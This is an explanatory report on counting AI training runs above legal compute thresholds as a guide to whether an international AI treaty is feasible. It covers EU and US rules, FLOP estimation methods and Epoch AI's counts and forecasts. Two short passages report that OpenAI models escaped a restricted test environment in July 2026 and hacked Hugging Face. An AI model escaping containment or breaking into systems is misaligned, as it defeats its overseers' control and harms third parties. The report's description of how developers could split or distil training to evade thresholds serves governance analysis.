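# Counting large AI training runs and the actors behind them as a guide to whether an AI treaty is feasible

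## Why people count AI training runs and the actors behind them

Some analysts judge the prospects of an international agreement on AI by counting the models that companies have trained with more than a given amount of computing power, the companies and states that could train another one, and the data centres that hold the chips for the job. They use these counts as a proxy for treaty tractability, which is harder to measure and means how feasible it is for states to negotiate a limit on AI development, monitor it and enforce it. Several hundred organisations in forty countries would be harder to bring together for negotiations than ten companies in two countries, and inspectors would have far more places to look.

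Counting large AI training runs and the actors behind them is attractive because it turns a vague political question into a number that anyone can track from year to year. The obvious weakness is that the count does not measure what those actors want.

### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The organisation that trains the model, called its developer, runs it on huge amounts of text and other data, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind that produces a new base model. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips run each user's question through the weights. One answer takes very little computation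 compared with a training run, but answering many millions of users takes a great deal. Many of the same chips can do either job, so a data centre that serves a chatbot today could be training a new model next month, which complicates any effort to monitor training.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these steps used to train it. Developers often don't publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much computation as a run of 10^25, even though the two figures look similar.

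Specialised chips do that work, and the usual yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Real training runs achieve less than that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the top speed, a single H100 would need about 800 years to complete 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same ten thousand chips more than nine months, or a hundred thousand chips one month. A hundred thousand H100s at full load draw about 70 megawatts before cooling and networking, enough for some 50,000 American homes, and they need a data centre built to hold them.

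Companies use many chips besides the H100, some faster and some slower. To add them up, analysts convert each into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is crude because it ignores differences in memory and in how well chips work together, and the ratio changes with the number format. But it lets analysts compare a data centre full of Google's chips with one full of Nvidia's. The word "compute" refers both to the operations a training run uses and to the chips that can perform them.

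### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to classify models. A model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train counts as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Its provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The notice is due within two weeks of when the provider reaches this threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it. It must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to make it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of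 Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Open-source models are not exempt from the notification, safety and security duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk at its own discretion, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. So the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is not quite the number the EU treats as most dangerous.

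The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Act that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies then made at an estimated cost of tens of millions of euros each. The law is meant to cover the most advanced models "at that point in time", but it uses a fixed threshold, an absolute amount of compute, which does not change as models advance. A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest run to date, would rise as runs grew. Legislators anticipated this problem and, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, required the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. In April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming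 test*, described the threshold as a leftover from 2023 that tens of models would pass within months. The Commission lists the threshold as under review.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act began only in August 2026 and is limited. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has about 40 people in its safety unit. The Act also generally exempts tests that a developer runs before release, so it was unclear whether it applied in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Civil society organisations have since complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The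 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A treaty between rival states would need that capacity even more, and the EU does not yet have it for companies that sell into its own market.

The American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. No publicly known model had reached that size, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but two states have since put the same threshold into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish information about a new model's intended uses and limits when they release it, and to report critical safety incidents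 to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under these laws, a company that crosses 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP takes on reporting and safety duties but can still train the model. Treaty proposals use the same kind of threshold much more restrictively, as a ceiling or as the point at which a developer needs permission. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on compute as early as November 2023.

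### Why treaty planners look at compute

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the clearest official case for focusing on compute. The Board is a group of independent scientists, and the brief presents their views, not the UN's position. It starts from a problem with verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Nobody can yet look inside a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) and reliably prove to an outsider what it will or won't do. An inspector therefore has to check something else, and compute is the easiest of a model's inputs to check.

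The Board gives five reasons:

- Compute is *necessary*. Frontier training takes huge amounts of it, and the amount had roughly doubled every six months over the previous decade.
- It is *detectable*, because large-scale development happens in big clusters of machines and data centres, which are easier to observe than data or algorithms.
- It is *excludable*. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that a government can withhold.
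- It is *quantifiable*, in operations per second, memory or the connections between devices.
- It is *concentrated*. Few companies have enough of it to develop frontier AI, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Growth in training compute causes problems for fixed legal thresholds. If compute doubles every six months, the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months and a hundredfold in a little over three years, roughly the time from 2023 to the end of 2026. On that trend, a model that just passes 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 uses about a hundredth of the compute of the largest. A frontier run is usually defined as one within a factor of ten of the largest so far, so this model falls well outside the definition. Compute growth alone will raise the number of models above a fixed threshold, even if the same few companies train all of them.

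The Board concedes that excludability is also a drawback. Some countries already restrict exports of key hardware, so a state subject to those controls has reason to see compute-based monitoring as another way to hold it back. According to the brief, a developer can also evade monitoring by renting chips in another jurisdiction, and experts disagree on whether chips that report on their own use could ever satisfy rival states, with answers ranging from two years' work to "total impossibility".

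The last of the five reasons matters most to anyone who counts actors, but it is also the least rigorous. It combines the small number of chipmakers with the small number of AI developers, though one need not imply the other. One manufacturer can sell to many customers, so the number of developers could multiply while there was still only one chipmaker. The Board concludes that a verification system would need "buy-in from a smaller number of players", but the players it has just described are companies, not the states that would be parties to a treaty.

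### The argument in four premises

The link from counts to treaties is usually left half spoken. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The most dangerous AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. Few actors hold that much compute.
3. The fewer the actors, the easier an agreement is to reach and to watch.
4. Their number is rising, and may pass a point beyond which an agreement is no longer possible.

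The first three premises together support the conclusion that a treaty is feasible, or at least more feasible than it would be if anyone could build dangerous AI. People who also accept the fourth tend to think that governments should act soon, because each year of delay adds parties to the negotiation and sites to inspect. The UN brief supports the first three premises, but its only support for the fourth is the word "currently" in its remark that only a few companies have the means.

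The premises can fail separately. The first weakens if developers learn to get the same dangerous abilities from less compute, because a treaty could then cover every large data centre and still miss a dangerous model. The second depends on the compute threshold and on whether the analyst counts the actors that have trained a model above it or all those that could afford to. The Commission estimates that a model at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, which most governments and a great many companies could afford, so even when only a handful had trained such a model, far more could have paid for one. The largest models cost much more, and fewer actors can afford them. The third premise is only that agreement is easier with fewer parties, and two parties that distrust each other can still fail to agree.

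The fourth premise contains two claims, that a treaty gets harder as the count rises and that there is a point of no return, or tipping point. The second does not follow from the first, because the count could rise for years while a treaty gets only slightly harder each year. To claim there is a point of no return, an analyst has to name something that changes abruptly or that nobody can undo. Publishing a model's weights is one candidate, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Another is letting thousands of chips into a country, because the government may never find them all again. But these are separate mechanisms, and a rising count is not evidence for either.

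### The politics of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 governments were openly discussing an international body, and the main obstacle was the attitude of the United States and China rather than the number of parties. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway, with leaders or ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds; it does not mention compute. The next day President Trump told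 the UN General Assembly that such oversight was a "globalist scheme", and neither the United States nor China backed the call, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). A week later, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), six governments and ten companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).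 The EU then renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that it hoped the Democrats' winning both chambers of Congress had weakened Trump's resistance. Canada, which has been promoting a "technology stability" board for AI, said on 3 December that such a body was needed very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

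## How a training run is measured and what counts as one

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, from the chips that trained it and how long they ran, or from how well the finished model does on tests. When analysts have enough information to use both of the first two methods, the results usually agree to within a factor of two. But leading developers mostly keep that information secret, so the counts include some of the best-known models based on test scores or informed guesses. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,700 models.

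### From the model's size and data

"Parameters" is another word for a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. That gives a simple formula:

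training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared this with a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula gives a close estimate here.

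A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

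The formula also leaves out the computation that produces training data, which can be nearly all of the total. Erben and colleagues show this with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the computation. Developers now train language models in a somewhat similar way, by having them attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The more they do this, the more the formula understates the total.

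### From the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that peak they achieve and by the number of seconds they run. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak, the calculation is:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

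The 40% is usually a guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation* documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, which would put this run between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^26. Many chips also work about twice as fast in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. These problems are small compared with not knowing how many of a company's chips were used to train a model, or for how long. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of both.

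For Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, Epoch AI's *Records* gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP when calculated from the chips and 8.4 × 10^23 from the parameters and tokens. Across 23 models where both calculations were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because it then doesn't have to guess how hard the chips worked. Erben and colleagues lean towards chips for regulation, because developers guard a model's design and dataset size more closely than their hardware. A cloud company could also confirm the chip figures. They also propose that developers report both results, so that the regulator could spot a mistake or an omission when the two are far apart.

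All this assumes that someone has the inputs. Epoch's database holds a training compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models.

### From test scores

When a developer publishes too little for either calculation, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of things like mathematics or general knowledge. Models with more training compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. The curve is flat at the bottom, where small models fail almost everything, and at the top, where large ones get almost everything right. For a model whose compute is unknown, Epoch uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks.

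Training methods also improve, so newer models get the same score with less compute. A curve fitted to old, inefficient models would overestimate the compute used to train new ones. Epoch therefore fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To test the method, Epoch held back models whose compute it knew, estimated their compute from their benchmark scores, and compared the results with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 and the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25, both above the EU threshold of 10^25. The estimate for Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so using benchmark scores alone would have wrongly placed it above the threshold.

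Estimating training compute from test scores also doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer and so can score higher than their training compute would suggest. Epoch doesn't use the method for these models. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 10^25 FLOP because the companies had enough chips and probably built each one on a model that was already that large. This is sensible, but it is more a judgement about the company than a measurement of the model. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so test scores are a much better guide to the models of 2023 and 2024 than to those of 2026.

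If an analyst infers a model's compute from its abilities, it is also circular to use that estimate as evidence that abilities depend on compute, which is the first premise of the case for a treaty. Epoch tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of that relationship.

### What the errors do near a threshold

Epoch AI labels the records in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 of the recorded one, respectively. These are 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one record in ten. The table applies these ranges to a model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The third column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

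| Label | 90% range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10^25 | Estimate needed for the whole range to exceed 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 85% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 63% | 3 × 10^26 |

A model with a Speculative estimate at twice the threshold is therefore only somewhat more likely than not to exceed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could likewise be on either side of the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 but notes that the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. In the same list, from about mid-2025, Epoch named 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not be sure about.

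These errors probably don't cancel out in a count. There are many more small models than large ones, so more sit just below a threshold than just above it, and random errors will move more models up across the threshold than down. Some errors also push every estimate the same way. If training has become more efficient since Epoch fitted its curves, all its estimates for newer models based on test scores will be too high.

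Developers know their own figures much better than outsiders do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could still be slightly over the 10^25 threshold, but an error of that size would misclassify far fewer models than an error of a factor of 3 or 10.

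### What counts as one run

Even with exact figures, the number of runs would still be unclear, because developers rarely stop at the base model. They produce it in a long stage called pre-training, which teaches it general abilities from a huge amount of data, and then improve it in shorter stages together called post-training.

Epoch and the Commission start from similar rules about what counts as a separate model. Epoch says it does not separately count releases built on a model that is already above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model, from the start of its large pre-training run onwards, as part of the same model. It adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and some data generation. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade the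 main model's answers. An inspector monitoring the developer's chips would therefore see more computation than the legal total includes.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, is usually easy to classify. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Anyone can download that model's weights and fine-tune it, so a count that included every variant would mostly measure the model's popularity. Epoch leaves the variants out. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff for a model in the systemic-risk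 class is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may be that large yet. When one is, the EU will count two models where Epoch's rule gives one. Compute may not be the best test of whether a model is new. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed.

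DeepSeek-R1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, after training V3's base model further in reasoning. According to Erben and colleagues, post-training took about 20% of R1's total compute, which would put that total at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 reasoned much better than V3 and the public saw it as a new model, but DeepSeek did not do a new pre-training run. In the EU's terms, R1 is a later stage of V3, and a count of runs would not include it separately.

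Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If any two of the three share a base model, the list includes the same pre-training run more than once. It is therefore safer to treat the list as a count of models than of runs.

Under the EU's rule, a model can also cross the threshold without a new run. A developer whose base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP passes 10^25 once it adds more than 10^24 FLOP of post-training, and must then notify the Commission. The extra computation a reasoning model does each time it answers a user does not count toward the total. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI after the training stage, notes that the EU threshold does not address this computation.

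### Models trained on other models' outputs

A developer can also train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens and the developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them, the training takes 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because there is no backward step, for a total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times as much as the training.

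How much of this compute counts depends on whether the developer keeps the text private. If it does, the Commission includes the compute used to generate the text, and the total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate text that the developer discards. A developer that kept only one token in ten would have generated 50 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put its small model far above the EU threshold. If the text is public, only the 9 × 10^23 FLOP counts, which is also what Epoch's usual formula gives. The total for the same small model could therefore be 9 × 10^23 FLOP or more than 4 × 10^25, about 45 times as much. None of these totals includes the compute used to train the larger model, although the small model may owe most of its ability to the larger one.

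Erben and colleagues had suggested leaving out the compute used to generate any text that a developer could reuse for other models. They compared such text to text written by people, and noted that it is hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists "synthetic data generation" among the things to include. The Commission's rule fits that wording better but is harder to apply, because a developer that buys text from another company's model will often not know how large that model is, and so cannot work out how much compute was used to produce the text.

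### Runs split between companies

When several organisations train a model together, they can be counted as one developer or as several. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an early version of Epoch's work on large models, includes a joint model in the tally of every organisation that took part, so the tallies add up to more than the number of models. The Commission decides case by case, but usually looks for a single provider, normally the group's coordinator.

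Companies can also train models separately and then combine their weights. If ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are combined, the Commission's rule counts the total, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest of the ten, because combining models does not increase their abilities in proportion to the compute used. They recognised that a developer could exploit their approach to hide compute.

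When one company continues another's training run, the finished model can exceed the EU's compute threshold without either company having to notify anyone. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second continues the training with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the first company stopped below it, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so by the Commission's test the second company isn't the provider of a new model. If the second company had used 3 × 10^24, it would have become the provider, and the full 1.1 × 10^25 would have been counted as its own. The Commission calls the one-third test "indicative" and could decide such a case differently, but it would first have to learn of the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States,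 and found that none had an independent technical way to detect a developer that stayed under a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or splitting its training.

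## How many models have crossed 10^25 and 10^26 operations

By mid-2025 developers had announced about 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and two or three that probably took more than 10^26. These are the latest totals backed by a published list of models. The totals for late 2026 must be a good deal higher, but it is unclear by how much, because developers disclose little about their newest models and never release some models.

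### Epoch's list

The oldest model on Epoch AI's list of 33 is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found four models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's data by the end of 2023, and they cite Epoch's own totals of 24 for the end of 2024 and 30 for April 2025. Most of the growth therefore came in 2024.

Epoch first reviewed all recent releases from the companies it knew had enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). To find models from less obvious developers, it searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. A language model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models already known to exceed the threshold (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Epoch also checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models.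 It then estimated the training compute of each candidate.

A search like this finds models that do well on tests, so Epoch would probably miss a mediocre model that a little-known developer trained with 10^25 FLOP and few people downloaded. The score cutoff for candidates also becomes less useful over time, because more and more models reach GPT-4's scores with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch has to rule out each one.

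Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute was just under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch put OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, mainly because people preferred their output and because both companies had plenty of chips. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model that large.

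Epoch rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Of the 25 models that have one, nine are below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to the 10^25 threshold that ordinary estimation error could put them below it. Inflection-2.5 is the clearest case. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch still entered it at 10^25, reasoning that the company would not have used less compute than it had on Inflection-2, a weaker model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch listed it.

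Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the threshold, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. If all of them did, the total for mid-2025 would be 55.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some of the eight models without an estimate could also be above it. Kumar and Manning also counted two in April 2025, but Claude Opus 4 came out a month later, so they must have counted a different model alongside Grok-3.

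### What the list leaves out

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page still listed a total of 33 models. Its wider database is more current, because Epoch searches automatically for new models every week and says it generally adds major ones within two weeks of release. In a summary of its findings, Epoch names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 isn't among the 33. Adding it would raise the number of known models above 10^26 from two to three, unless xAI built it on the same base model as Grok-3, since Epoch counts each base model once.

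Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and someone has probably trained a larger model since. Epoch estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run ten times the size of Grok 4, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would be expected by December 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports a lower figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. His figure is weak evidence because it is a round number and he was arguing against a low threshold. But on either figure, the leading models of late 2026 are far above 10^26, and the public count includes almost none of them.

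The main reason is that developers no longer publish the information analysts need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes. Even in 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models. Epoch calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew over a thousand citations or a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop, or had clear historical importance.

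Counts of models become less complete further below the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Only 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A count of notable models with known compute would therefore have found about a quarter of the total. Epoch thinks the shortfall can be that large for any threshold 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the largest run. In 2023 this hardly affected the count at 10^25, because any model that large was famous. If the largest runs now use 10^27 FLOP or more, 10^25 is at least 100 times smaller, and a developer can cross it without attracting much notice.

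These counts leave out any model that a company keeps to itself. Epoch thinks the largest models of any period usually become public. That may be true eventually, but a company can use a model internally for months first. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). OpenAI had not released that model, so a count of releases would not include it. Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may still apply to such models. A treaty that limited training would have to cover them, since a developer could otherwise avoid the limit by not releasing the model.

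### Official counts

Governments can demand the figures that outsiders have to estimate, but they have published almost nothing. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list.

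The EU's AI Office must already have a working list of the models that pose systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the Office had already spent a year receiving information from these providers and discussing compliance with them. None of these accounts gives the number of models or providers involved. The nearest thing to an official number is still the "handful of companies" in the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

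An EU list would not match Epoch's. As Kumar and Manning point out, the AI Act doesn't cover a model that a company trains and offers only in China, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose models. The EU list could also include entries that Epoch leaves out, from companies that modify other developers' models. The US government lost its most direct way to keep its own count when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

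### Epoch's forecast for 10^26

Because data after mid-2025 are sparse, forecasts from spring 2025 are the best available guide to the totals for late 2026. In May 2025, Epoch used six inputs to forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Three of them determine the size of the largest run in each year: how much its developer spends on the computing cluster, how much performance a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. For early 2025 Epoch took a cluster costing about $3 billion and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 for each H100 with its share of servers and networking, the middle of Epoch's range, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If they work at half their peak speed, the run comes to

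83,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

which is not far from Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

The other three inputs determine how many models there are and how they compare with the largest. Epoch projects the total number of notable models for each year. It then compares the size of models from 2010 to 2024 with the largest run of their time. In most years, a few were close to the largest and many were far smaller. Epoch adjusts this pattern so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. For a given year, it draws the projected number of models at random from the adjusted pattern and counts those above 10^26 operations.

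Epoch ran this for three scenarios, which differ in spending, the total number of models, and how many models are close to the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models a year in 2030 | Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
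| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they had under construction in 2025, are disappointed with the results and stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon and fund many developers at once. Epoch estimates that training alone would take about 50 gigawatts in 2030 in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one. All the world's AI data centres had about 11 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Epoch had already cut its original spending figures because the power needs looked too high, and it still calls the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely, so the 528 is better read as an upper limit than as a number to plan for.

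The forecast for the start of 2027 depends most on how many models are trained with nearly as much compute as the largest, because only those are big enough to pass 10^26 operations. The range of 10 to 80 models therefore largely reflects different opinions about how many developers would train models close to the leader's in compute. By 2030 a run of 10^26 would be about average for a notable model, so the total number of models matters far more.

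Epoch tested a simplified version of its method by using data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. About 20 models passed 10^25 in 2024, so an error of five is noticeable but doesn't change the overall conclusion. These results are reasonable, especially for the test from 2019, because its data ended before GPT-3 and the rush into large language models.

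### Kumar and Manning's forecast

A month before Epoch's forecast, Kumar and Manning published one that starts from the world's total AI compute instead of the largest training run. They estimated how fast that total grows from two sources. Past training runs suggested 6.3-fold growth a year, while a 2024 forecast by Dean, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI, suggested 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, which comes to about 4.1-fold a year, and they acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

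The forecast assumes that 40% of this compute trains models that developers later release, and that the share falls to 30% in 2027. The rest goes to serving users and running experiments. Nobody outside the companies knows the real split, and published estimates for 2024 range from 40% to 90%.

The next step is to set the size of each year's largest run by assuming that it takes between 5% and 50% of the compute used to train all models released that year. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.

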